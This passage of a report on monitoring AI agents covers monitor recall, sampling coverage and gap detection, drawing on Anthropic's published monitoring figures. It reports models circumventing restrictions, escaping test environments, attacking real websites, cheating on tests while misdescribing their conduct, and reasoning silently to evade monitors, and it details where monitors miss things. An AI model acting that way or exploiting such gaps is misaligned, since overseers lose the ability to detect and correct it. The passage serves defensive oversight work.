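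A practical approach is to hold a few kinds of action until a person has reviewed them, and to review the rest afterwards. If an agent pays 300 refunds a month and 30 of them go to a new card, reviewing those 30 before payment takes perhaps an hour or two a month. Fraud is also more likely among them than among the other refunds, so a larger share of the holds will be justified than if every refund were held.

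For offline monitors, the delay includes every step up to the response. If the monitor runs at night and reviewers work on weekdays, a flag from Friday evening waits until Monday. That delay is fine for a rude reply but much too long for some attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen developer token (a code that grants access) to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A nightly monitor would have helped investigators afterward, but it would have been too late to protect the company.

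After their agents acted on real systems or people outside tests, Anthropic and AISI both added monitoring that runs during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The announcement gives no recall or false positive rate for the classifier. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among three changes that AISI committed to before resuming its riskiest tests. These decisions are good evidence that both organisations found later review too slow for such tests.

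A blocking monitor also needs a description of what the agent is allowed to do. Anthropic recommends that outside testers give their monitors the scope of each exercise, because the same action can be legitimate in one task and forbidden in another. The retailer's monitor would need the current refund policy, and someone would have to update the monitor whenever the policy changes.

### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

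Anthropic's April update gives measurements for a monitoring system in daily use. It covers the company's internal use of Mythos Preview, mainly as an agent that writes and runs code.

Two offline monitors examine this traffic, and both use Opus 4.6, an earlier and less capable model. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompts, so it can compare the agent's actions with what it was asked to do. This second monitor checks everything the first one flags and a share of other traffic.

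Each monitor has a second stage that filters out common false positives. Software then summarizes the remaining transcripts so that researchers see the most worrying actions first. The researchers read roughly 50 traces a week and escalate the serious ones.

For the monitor that reads prompts, the second stage removes 95 per cent of the flags it receives. To check whether it also discards true flags, staff placed five known bad transcripts in a day's traffic, and the second stage kept four. The 95 and 80 per cent in the example above are based on these results. With only five transcripts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share kept runs from about 38 to 96 per cent, so the second stage in the example might keep anywhere from 34 to 87 of the 90 true flags. Anthropic had not run a similar test on the other monitor's second stage, and it regularly changed the filters without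 measuring the effect on recall.

There is more evidence about the first stage. Anthropic tested two versions of the monitor that reads prompts. One gives its verdict immediately, and the other, which Anthropic adopted later, reasons in writing before giving one. The table shows how much of each kind of material each version flagged.

| Material | Immediate verdict | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
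| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Internal transcripts of reckless or insecure actions | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Simulated tasks with a harmful side task, where the agent reasons in writing | 94% | 97% |
| Internal test set, after 400,000 tokens of harmless text | 77% | 87% |
| A set of 20 hard transcripts | 90% | 87% |
| The same 20, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
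| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The monitor that reads only the agent's writing flagged 96 per cent of a set of simulated conversations chosen for stealthy behaviour, and 1.2 per cent of ordinary traffic. It flagged only 72 per cent of a set of single passages of reasoning that staff produced by prompting a model to play a misaligned character. In some of the passages it missed, the model considers a harmful action and then rejects it. Missing a rejected idea is less serious than missing an action, but Anthropic would still like to catch the clear cases.

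Test sets like these are good for comparing versions of a monitor. Written reasoning raised the flag rate on most of the harmful material, but it also more than tripled the rate on ordinary traffic, adding about 7,000 flags per million exchanges. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so nearly all of these added flags are presumably false, and the flag rate on ordinary traffic is a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate.

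They are much less useful for estimating how much real harm the monitor misses, partly because an invented transcript may be more obvious than a real one. The seven internal transcripts are probably the most informative material in the table, since people had often noticed the behaviour without the monitor's help. But catching five of seven is compatible with a recall of anywhere from about 36 to 92 per cent. Anthropic also acknowledges that recall could be very low against a model that knew the monitors' weaknesses.

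Long transcripts are a particular problem for agents, whose tasks can run for hours. In the hard set, adding harmless text reduced the newer version's recall from 87 to 63 per cent. A still longer version of the test reduced it to 32 per cent, though Anthropic considers that test less realistic because its monitor runs many times during one transcript. A deployer can also run its monitor repeatedly. The retailer's monitor, for example, could read a twenty-step complaint after every five steps as well as at the end.

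In real use, the system surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company, along with several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. But it failed to surface two incidents in which the model mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage dropped them, probably because it focused on threats that Anthropic considers more dangerous.

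Any organisation could repeat that failure. If the retailer tunes its second stage to find fraud, that stage will drop the conversation in which the agent was cruel to a recently widowed customer. The retailer would do better to sort the flags by type before discarding any, so that the fraud team gets the suspicious refunds and the head of customer service gets the cruel replies.

### Judging a flag and acting on it

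When seven flags in eight are false, a reviewer who dismisses every flag is usually right, so careless dismissal is hard to notice. Anthropic had a related problem with the simulated tasks it uses to train models. Its monitors flagged flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

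In the example with a million exchanges, if reviewers wrongly dismiss one in ten of the 72 true flags that reach them, about 65 remain. To catch these mistakes, the retailer could require a short written reason for every dismissal and have a second person review a random tenth of the dismissals.

Reviewers should also judge the agent by its actions, not by its account of them. The Decoder reports on AISI's study of models that cheat on capability tests. When researchers asked the models about their conduct, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented forbidden actions as permitted. A reviewer who asks the complaints agent why it paid a new card may therefore get a plausible answer that has little to do with what happened. The tool calls and the payment record are better evidence.

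Once a reviewer confirms harm, someone has to act quickly. If only an engineer can remove the agent's permission to pay, a reviewer who confirms a theft on Saturday can do little except send an email. The retailer should decide beforehand what reviewers may do themselves:

| What the reviewer confirms | Immediate action | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| One refund that breaks the policy | Reverse the payment if possible | Search for refunds with the same error |
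| A thief using a customer's account | Lock the account | Contact the owner and check recent orders |
| The agent opening other customers' orders | Remove its access to the order search | Tell the privacy officer, who decides whether the law requires a report |
| Many wrong payments within an hour | Pause all payments by the agent | Return to the last version that worked |

Pausing one permission is usually better than switching off the whole agent, because customers can still get answers while staff handle the refunds.

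At Anthropic, staff use an internal messaging channel to report strange behaviour, then decide how thoroughly to investigate it. A major problem may get its own task force, while a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm is less likely to be investigated. When an investigation seems worthwhile, Anthropic expects staff to reverse the effects, look for similar actions, and add a security or monitoring fix to prevent a repeat, with changes to training coming later.

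Once the original problem is fixed, reviewers can easily skip looking for similar actions, but this search can find some of the harm that the monitors missed. The example process finds 72 of 100 harmful exchanges, and some of the other 28 may have the same causes as those it found. If an outdated policy file led to one wrong refund, the reviewer can search for every refund that used the file, including those that no monitor flagged.

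Anthropic has not measured how well its follow-up investigations work. It expects them to catch blatant misbehaviour but says they may not reliably catch subtler problems where the evidence is ambiguous.

### Misuse by customers

AI suppliers also have to look for customers who use their models to harm other people. Classifiers on Anthropic's generally available models scan inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited hacking work. A threat intelligence team investigates organised misuse.

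The team's September report covers operations the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including hacking, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. In each case, Anthropic stopped the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

Closing an account doesn't return data that a criminal has already stolen, so delay matters even more here than with the retailer's refunds. In one case, attackers stole a company's AI API keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A deployer can check its own records for signs of this. If the complaints agent's key is used for requests about another company's network, somebody other than the agent is using it.

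The report is convincing evidence that this kind of review finds serious operations, but it doesn't show what share of them the review finds. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and says they are not typical. Only one involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, a case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). Anthropic points to strong safeguards on Mythos as a reason for the low number. Fewer users or undetected misuse could also help explain it, and the published cases don't show which of these explanations is right.

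### Reports from users and staff

People sometimes notice harm that no monitor was looking for. Anthropic's users report odd behaviour through a thumbs-down button, by email and on social media, and its staff find faults while reviewing the code and research its models produce. Several sources, including user reports, offline monitoring and tests, showed that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions in order to get around an obstacle. That agreement is stronger evidence than extra flags from one monitor, because a user and a classifier are unlikely to share the same blind spot.

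Ordinary security tools can help too. During one of AISI's tests, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leak.

The retailer's warehouse staff might notice three replacement tables going to the same address in a week, though each conversation could look unremarkable on its own. Staff need a simple way to report this, and the report should enter the same queue as the monitors' flags. Otherwise it may sit unread in a manager's inbox, and the agent may send another table before anyone investigates.

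### Signals that are getting weaker

Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let AISI monitor advanced models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while those solved by the best earlier model in the test would take about six. If a model can do that much silently, a monitor may have little reasoning to read before the agent acts.

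Anthropic and OpenAI have seen similar changes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The direction is fairly clear because the two companies' findings agree, but it is less clear how much the trend matters for ordinary deployments. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitors useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The retailer can prepare by having its monitors also use tool calls and payment records, which exist whether or not the agent writes out its reasoning.

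Models are also becoming more likely to suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment test. Anthropic counted only cases where the suspicion shaped a choice the model made, and found them in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

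This objection is fair and also applies to tests of monitors. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the test transcripts may not resemble the harm the monitor has to find in real traffic, so recall measured on them could be too high or too low. This is another reason to keep confirmed cases from real use, even if there are only a few.

Developers can also monitor what happens inside the model. As a language model works, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe these numbers in words and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When they applied the method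 to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The tools' training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a fluent description could still mislead a reviewer. For now, the monitors are better suited to adding evidence about a suspicious case than to deciding alone whether an agent may act.

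The retailer can't use this method on its complaints agent because it rents the language model and never receives the activations. A company that runs a model with downloadable weights could try it, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and ready-made versions for several popular open models.

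## Measuring coverage and choosing how much to sample

Even a very good monitor misses problems in conversations it doesn't read. Having the best monitor read everything is usually too expensive, so an organisation has to measure what share of conversations its monitoring covers and decide how much coverage is enough.

### Four measures of coverage

The group that owns the retailer knew of 42 live AI systems after its search and estimated that there were about 45. Suppose it now gives each of the 42 a monitor. Each month, the 42 systems carry out 1,000,000 tasks in total, and each monitor examines 50 of its system's tasks. The group's dashboard shows "100% of systems monitored".

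| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems (whole group) | Live systems with a working monitor | All live systems, including an estimate of those not yet found | 42 of about 45, or 93% |
| Traffic (whole group) | Tasks that a monitor examined | All tasks in the same month | 2,100 of 1,000,000, or 0.2% |
| Time (complaints agent) | Hours when the monitor was working | Hours when the agent was in use | 648 of 720, or 90% |
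| Kinds of risk (complaints agent) | Kinds with a monitor that has passed a seeded test | Kinds that the retailer has listed for this agent | 4 of 8, or 50% |

The dashboard is accurate, in that every system on the list has a monitor, but about 998 tasks in every 1,000 go unexamined.

The total number of live systems is the hardest denominator to get right. Before the search, the inventory listed 36 live systems, so coverage would have been 100 per cent if all 36 had monitors. Six more systems were running without an inventory entry, so they were missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Counting them would have lowered coverage to 86 per cent, and also counting the three that the group thinks it still hasn't found would have lowered it to 80 per cent, although the monitoring itself had not got worse.

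A whole stream of traffic can be missing in the same way. For about eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company's February risk report left those platforms out of its scope. A coverage figure for everything in scope could therefore have been 100% that month without counting those platforms.

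Traffic figures depend on what the organisation counts. The complaints agent has 10,000 conversations a month and pays 300 refunds. A monitor that reads only the conversations with refunds covers 3 per cent of conversations and 100 per cent of payments. Counting tasks gives a two-step task the same weight as one with 200 tool calls, so counting actions as well is useful for agents.

Coverage over time is more useful when the retailer measures it in conversations instead of hours. A monitor that fails for three days out of 30 works 90 per cent of the time. If those three days fall in the January sale and account for a quarter of the period's conversations, the monitor covers only 75 per cent of them.

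A percentage is least suited to measuring coverage of kinds of risk, because the list contains only the risks that somebody thought of. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, quotes the list of behaviours that the company's monitors look for and suggests adding anything the monitor cannot make sense of. This addition can catch some unlisted risks with little extra effort. For known risks, a grid with a row for each system and a column for each kind of risk is better than a single figure, because it shows which systems are not monitored for which risks.

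### Combining the measures

Suppose the group improves its monitoring. Now 95 per cent of its AI activity takes place in systems it knows about, and its logs capture 98 per cent of that activity. A monitor examines 25 per cent of what is in the logs and flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions it examines. The share of all harmful actions that the monitor flags is then:

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.21, or 21 per cent

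Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 950 happen in known systems, and 931 of those leave a log. The monitor examines about 233 of the logged actions and flags about 209. If a second stage keeps 80 per cent of the true flags and reviewers confirm 90 per cent of what reaches them, someone acts on about 15 per cent of the original 1,000.

The calculation is most useful for deciding what to improve. Finding every unknown system would raise the 21 per cent to 22, a monitor with perfect recall would raise it to 23, and doubling the sampling rate would raise it to 42.

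These results hold only if the sample is random and each percentage is a share of what got through the previous step. The first percentage must also be a share of activity rather than of systems, because the three missing systems could carry out 1 per cent of the group's tasks or 20 per cent.

The biggest assumption is that harmful actions are spread in the same way as ordinary ones. Unknown systems may account for only 5 per cent of activity but 30 per cent of harm, since nobody has reviewed them. The first factor would then be 0.70 and the result about 15 per cent, before any second stage.

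Anthropic made a similar assumption in April, when it argued that the incomplete coverage of its internal agents probably works much like a fixed reduction in its monitors' recall. That is reasonable for faults that can happen anywhere, but less convincing when the same thing causes both the fault and the gap in coverage. For example, a team that builds an agent in a hurry may well skip the tests and forget to set up the monitor.

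### Weighting by risk

Some tasks can do much more damage than others, so it seems natural to give them more weight. The coverage figure then depends on the weights chosen, even when the monitoring stays the same. Suppose the retailer's monitor examines all 300 conversations with refunds and 5 per cent of the other 9,700. Without weighting, coverage is 785 of 10,000 conversations, or 8 per cent. If each refund conversation counts as much as ten others, coverage is 27 per cent. If it counts as much as 50 others, coverage is 63 per cent.

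Weights are helpful when they come from something the retailer can measure, such as the money paid out or the number of people affected. Weights based on the retailer's own risk classes mislead, because a harmful system in the lowest class gets a low weight, and leaving it unmonitored barely changes the total. A retailer that reports a weighted figure should publish the unweighted one beside it and keep the weights fixed between reports, so that readers can tell whether coverage improved or the weights changed.

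### The chance of catching at least one case

Faults often repeat, so a monitor that examines only some of the traffic may get several chances to find one. Let s be the sampling rate and r the recall. The monitor examines and flags any particular harmful item with probability s × r. If there are n harmful items and each one's fate is independent of the others', it misses them all with probability (1 − s·r)^n. Therefore:

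chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − s·r)^n

Suppose an outdated policy file causes 100 wrong refunds in a month. A monitor that examines 5 per cent of conversations, with 90 per cent recall on those it examines, has a 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one. A reviewer can then find the cause and search for the rest. If a thief obtains a single refund that month, the same monitor has a 4.5 per cent chance of flagging it. Sampling therefore works well for repeated faults but poorly for single events, which is another reason to check every refund to a new card.

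When there are few harmful calls to a model, the chance of examining at least one depends heavily on the sampling rate. With ten harmful calls and a sampling rate of 25 per cent, that chance is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94 per cent. With a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent.

Those figures would be wrong if all ten calls belonged to one task and the monitor sampled whole tasks. It would then examine all ten calls or none, so at a sampling rate of 25 per cent the chance of examining any of them would be 25 per cent.

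The monitor's mistakes are not independent either. If it misreads the first call because it has no copy of the refund policy, it will probably misread the other nine for the same reason. At 25 per cent sampling and 90 per cent recall, the formula gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one flag. If there is instead a 90 per cent chance that the monitor recognises this kind of harm in every call it checks, and a 10 per cent chance that it recognises it in none, the chance of a flag falls to 85 per cent.

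The formula leaves out one advantage of sampling single calls. An agent's prompt usually contains the earlier steps of the task, so a monitor that reads the tenth call's prompt also covers the previous nine steps. If a task has ten calls and the sampling rate is 25 per cent, the first step has a 94 per cent chance of being examined, the last has a 25 per cent chance, and the average is 72 per cent. The last step may be an important one, such as a payment, so it makes sense to run the monitor once more when each task ends.

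Anthropic's own risk assessment relies on misbehaviour being repeated, because each extra incident gives monitors another chance to catch it. If a model misbehaved at random, with the same small probability at each of many opportunities, the chance of exactly one incident could not exceed about 37 per cent, so the model would be more likely to misbehave either never or at least twice. But two incidents are enough for reliable detection only if monitors examine nearly all traffic. With 90 per cent recall, the chance of flagging at least one of two incidents is 99 per cent if the monitor examines all traffic, 40 per cent if it examines a quarter, and under half of one per cent if it examines 0.2 per cent.

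### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the retailer's monitor examines 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds none harmful. The true rate of harmful conversations may still be above zero. If a share p of all conversations is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a sample of n with no harmful conversations rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

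For a sample of 1,000 conversations and perfect recall, the limit is 0.3 per cent, or 30 harmful conversations in a month of 10,000. For a sample of n conversations and recall r, the limit is 3/(r·n), so at 80 per cent recall the limit for the same sample rises to 0.375 per cent, or about 38 conversations.

Recall is uncertain too. The Anthropic monitor caught five of seven real cases, so its recall could be anywhere from 36 to 92 per cent. With that range, the limit for 1,000 clean conversations could be from 0.33 to 0.83 per cent, and a cautious retailer would use the higher figure.

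The rule also holds only if the items are independent. If an engineer examines 3,000 calls from 100 tasks, and the calls within a task tend to be all good or all bad, the effective sample size is much closer to 100 than to 3,000. The limit is then near 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Rearranging the formula gives the sample size needed to support a claim. With 90 per cent recall, the retailer needs about 33,000 clean conversations to show that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful. Collecting them would take more than three months, even if the monitor read every conversation. A small deployer therefore cannot rule out rare harms using its own traffic alone, and has to rely partly on tests or on evidence from other users of the same system.

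Some harms that developers look for are even rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found agents getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of outputs and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. At 0.0002 per cent, or two cases per million, a random sample of 10,000 outputs has about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one case.

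### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic has published unusually detailed rates for monitoring its own staff's AI use. thezvi quotes the August description, which covers the period up to 15 July. One of the two monitors reads only what the agent writes, and the other also reads the prompts.

The last three columns of this table apply the formulas above to each rate. All three assume that items are independent, and the last two also assume 90 per cent recall. The final column gives the highest long-run rate that would still be plausible after a month with a million items of that type and no true flags.

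| Type of internal traffic | Monitor reads | Share examined | Chance of examining at least one of ten harmful items | Harmful items needed for a 95% chance of a flag | Rate still plausible after no flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Outputs | All | 100% | 2 | 3 per million |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Outputs | 5% | 40% | 66 | 67 per million |
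| Tool calls that might have an important effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompts and outputs | 25% | 94% | 12 | 13 per million |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and outputs | 0.2% | 2% | About 1,660 | 1,700 per million |
| All traffic, as an additional sample | Prompts and outputs | 0.02% | 0.2% | About 16,600 | 17,000 per million |

The rows overlap, which improves coverage of the most common coding agents. The first monitor reads all of their outputs that include written reasoning, and the second reads everything the first one flags plus its own 25 per cent sample. Because prompts repeat earlier steps, about half of the text from the common agent software eventually reaches the second monitor, according to rud.is, and that is good coverage for a repeated fault.

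Coverage is much lower outside those agents. At a 0.2 per cent sampling rate, an absence of flags is almost no evidence against a fault that happens ten times. Anthropic also acknowledges that it does not apply the 0.02 per cent sample consistently, which matters because this sample is the only one meant to reach every kind of traffic.

The table leaves out some traffic. The monitors cover "most internal users", but according to rud.is, they did not cover all use of Anthropic's sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic also excludes some uses other than coding, though it keeps logs of most of that traffic. The overall share can't be calculated from the rates alone because it also depends on how much traffic is in each row.

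The rates hardly changed between April and August, but Anthropic described the total differently. In April, it wrote that the setup covered "the majority of agentic usage". In the August version that thezvi quotes, it wrote "large amounts". Either agent use was growing faster than the monitoring, or the company had become more careful with its wording.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models. The table may therefore understate current coverage, but the announcement gives no new sampling rates, so nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

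Anthropic had a separate gap in its monitoring of tests of new models. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. By thezvi's count, three runs out of 141,006 involved attacks on real websites. Even a perfect monitor reviewing a random 10 per cent of the runs would have had a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one of the three. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have had to review 63 per cent. The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress.

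### Few other companies publish figures

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring of internal agents. It recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, how many planted bad transcripts reach a human, how many of those the human escalates, and how long detection takes.

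OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. As GovAI's paper points out, this reveals little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The paper also criticises Anthropic for reporting what its monitors flag but not what survives the later filters. That is slightly too harsh, since Anthropic did run one such test with five transcripts, but the concern is sound. thezvi finds that the second stage described in August cuts false positives about 185-fold but also discards most of the true positives in two of the tests. In the formulas above, r should therefore be the recall of the whole process, which could be below 50 per cent for some kinds of harm.

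METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more companies. METR, an independent evaluator, received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored AI internally. The public report is less useful for comparing the companies' coverage, because they could redact or anonymise what they supplied, or withdraw without METR announcing it. METR also avoided inviting safety comparisons between them.

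US federal agencies publish counts of their AI uses in the inventories described earlier. These counts don't show what share of the agencies' AI uses is listed or how much of each system's traffic anyone examines.

### How much monitoring to pay for

Even the EU AI Act sets no sampling rate, so the organisation has to choose one. The choice depends on whether the organisation wants to estimate how often something goes wrong or to catch each case.

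The precision of an estimate depends on how many tasks are sampled and hardly at all on what share of the total they make up. A random sample of 1,000 tasks is about as informative for a system with 20 million tasks as for one with 20,000. The share matters when the goal is to catch individual harmful tasks. If a monitor reads one task in ten, it will miss at least nine in ten harmful tasks on average, however large the system is.

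Suppose the group's 42 systems fall into three classes. Four high-risk systems carry out 50,000 tasks a month, of which 100 are harmful. Twelve medium-risk systems carry out 200,000, with 40 harmful ones. The other 26 carry out 750,000, with 15 harmful ones. As before, a strong monitor costs 5 cents a task and a cheap one 0.1 cents. The strong one has 80 per cent recall. The cheap one flags more readily, so it has 90 per cent recall but also a 1 per cent false positive rate.

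| Plan | Tasks the strong monitor reads | Monthly cost | Harmful tasks the strong monitor flags, out of 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor on 10% of every system | 100,000 | €5,000 | 12 |
| Strong monitor on 100% of high-risk tasks, 20% of medium and 1% of low | 97,500 | €4,875 | 87 |
| Cheap monitor on everything, strong monitor on its flags | About 10,100 | About €1,500 | 112 |
| Strong monitor on everything | 1,000,000 | €50,000 | 124 |

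These costs leave out reviewers' time, but the case against uniform sampling is still strong because sampling by risk finds seven times as many harmful tasks for about the same money.

The cost of finding one harmful task is the cost of examining one task divided by (rate of harm × recall). This is about €31 in the high-risk class, €310 in the medium class and €3,100 in the low class. If a harmful task in the low class typically costs someone €20, the group could do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

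The third plan is cheaper still and finds more, but the strong monitor reads only what the cheap one flags. A classifier trained to recognise theft may flag hardly any cases of a new problem, such as the agent giving dangerous advice about assembling a wardrobe. The best arrangement is probably to combine the second and third plans, so that the cheap monitor reads everything and the strong one reads both the flagged cases and a random sample, with more taken from the high-risk systems. This would cost about €6,400 a month.

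### A minimum for every system

Sampling by risk is only as good as the risk classification. Suppose the group has wrongly put one system in the lowest class, and 60 of the 30,000 tasks it carries out each month are harmful. Sampling 1 per cent of its tasks has a 38 per cent chance of flagging at least one harmful task in the first month, and a 94 per cent chance within six months. Uniform sampling at 10 per cent would have a 99 per cent chance in the first month.

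This is the best argument for uniform monitoring, but a minimum level of monitoring for every system provides much of the same protection with fewer resources. thezvi argues for something similar in the case of Anthropic, whose monitors skip any step in which the agent doesn't use a tool. Such a step could still contain a plan or an attempt to persuade the user, so every output should have a small chance of being examined, however harmless it seems.

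The minimum works better as a number of tasks than as a percentage. At 1 per cent, a system with 1,000 tasks a month would have only ten examined, and ten clean tasks can't rule out a failure rate of almost a third. The strong monitor could instead read 300 tasks a month from each of the 26 low-risk systems, or 7,800 in total, for €390 a month, about the same as before. For each system, 300 clean tasks would rule out a failure rate much above 1 per cent. If a system has fewer than 300 tasks, the monitor can read them all.

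Sampling a minimum amount from each system takes human effort as well as computing power, because somebody has to learn what a bad result looks like for each one. The lighter checks described earlier are enough for the stock forecaster and the smallest AI features.

The group should log everything where privacy and cost allow, and sample only when choosing what to examine, so that reviewers can search the unexamined tasks later. Cribl's *Architecting AI observability for success*, from a vendor of logging software, estimates that an agent produces 40 to 75 records per interaction, and that including full text can make a 300-byte record 50 to 100 times as large. Even if every record had full text, the complaints agent's 10,000 conversations would take up at most about 23 gigabytes a month. A retailer can store that cheaply, but the decision is harder for a developer with hundreds of millions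 of exchanges.

Reviewers' time is often the tighter limit. Anthropic's researchers were still reading only about 50 traces a week in August. If a company doubles its sampling rate but its reviewers read no more traces, the filters have to discard more flags, and the extra coverage may add few findings. The retailer should budget for the monitor and the reviewers' time together.

### Managing to the percentage

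The easiest way to meet a coverage target may do little for safety. Suppose the retailer requires its team to examine half of all conversations. Questions about delivery dates make up 60 per cent of the complaints agent's traffic and are quick to read, so the team could exceed the target by examining only those, without checking any refunds.

A team can also raise its coverage figure by leaving systems out of the denominator. It can call a live system a pilot so that it doesn't count, or avoid searching for unmonitored systems. Attaching a rule that never fires to a minor system and recording that system as monitored also raises the figure.

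Anthropic's long-term goal is vulnerable to this too. thezvi quotes its plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all "critical" AI development activities and use AI to analyse the logs. That would be a large improvement on 0.2 per cent, but a lot depends on who decides what is critical, because a narrow definition would make the goal easier to reach.

The retailer can make such shortcuts harder by setting a separate minimum for each class of traffic and requiring a seeded test before a system counts as monitored. Someone other than the people who run the monitors should decide which systems belong in the denominator. Security staff could keep the list of those systems, since they already search the network and have no coverage target to meet.

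## How gaps in monitoring are found

A coverage figure counts the monitoring that an organisation believes it has. If the monitor on a retailer's complaints agent crashes, the dashboard may still count the agent as monitored, so the retailer needs checks that look for gaps directly. Each check tests only some of the steps between a system going live and a person acting on a flag, so a team can pass one check for years while a gap remains at a step it doesn't test.

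| Step that fails | Example at the retailer | A check that reveals it | A check that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| System unknown | A new tool for booking interviews is missing from the inventory | Comparing the inventory with bills and network records | Seeded tests, which staff run only on systems they know about |
| Records missing | Customers' photographs never reach the log | Comparing the server's count of requests with the monitor's | A signal that the monitor is running |
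| Monitor switched off | A software update stops the refund monitor | A regular signal from the monitor, or a seeded test | An inventory entry that lists the monitor |
| Sampling too thin | The monitor reads 50 tasks a month from a busy system | Calculating how common a fault must be for the sample to include it | Comparing counts, which confirms only that the planned sample arrived |
| Risk not looked for | No monitor looks for dangerous advice about assembling a wardrobe | People reading unflagged conversations at random | Seeded tests of known risks |
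| Flag not acted on | A flag about a stolen account sits unread | Following every flag to a recorded decision | The number of flags raised |

Thin sampling is the easiest gap to find, because staff need only arithmetic. By the rule of three, a random sample of 50 tasks a month will reliably include an example of a fault only if the fault affects about 6 per cent of tasks or more.

### Signals that a monitor is running

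The simplest check is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends every minute to a second program on another machine. If three messages in a row fail to arrive, the second program alerts whoever is on duty. The programs run on separate machines so that a power cut to the monitor's machine doesn't also stop the alert.

A heartbeat message that confirms only that the monitor is running will keep arriving even if the monitor has received no records for days. A more useful heartbeat includes the time of the last record the monitor finished reading and the number it has read in the past hour. Neither figure shows whether the monitor is applying an outdated rule, such as last year's refund policy.

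### Unexpected falls in volume

An alarm on the number of records or flags can catch failures that a heartbeat misses. The retailer's monitor raises about 278 flags a month, or nine a day. If flags arrive independently, a day with none would occur by chance about once in 30 years, so such a day is a good reason to call an engineer.

Partial failures are harder to notice. If the monitor lost half the conversations, it would raise four or five flags a day, but chance produces four or fewer on about one day in 20 even when the monitor is working. The weekly total is a better guide because it would fall from about 65 to about 32, which chance almost never produces. The alarm should also use flags per thousand conversations, so that a quiet week in the shop doesn't set it off.

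Watching for a drop in flags works poorly for monitors that look for rare problems. If a monitor raises one flag a week on average, it has a 5 per cent chance of raising none in any given three weeks, even when it is working. It could be broken for most of a month before anyone had reason to suspect a fault.

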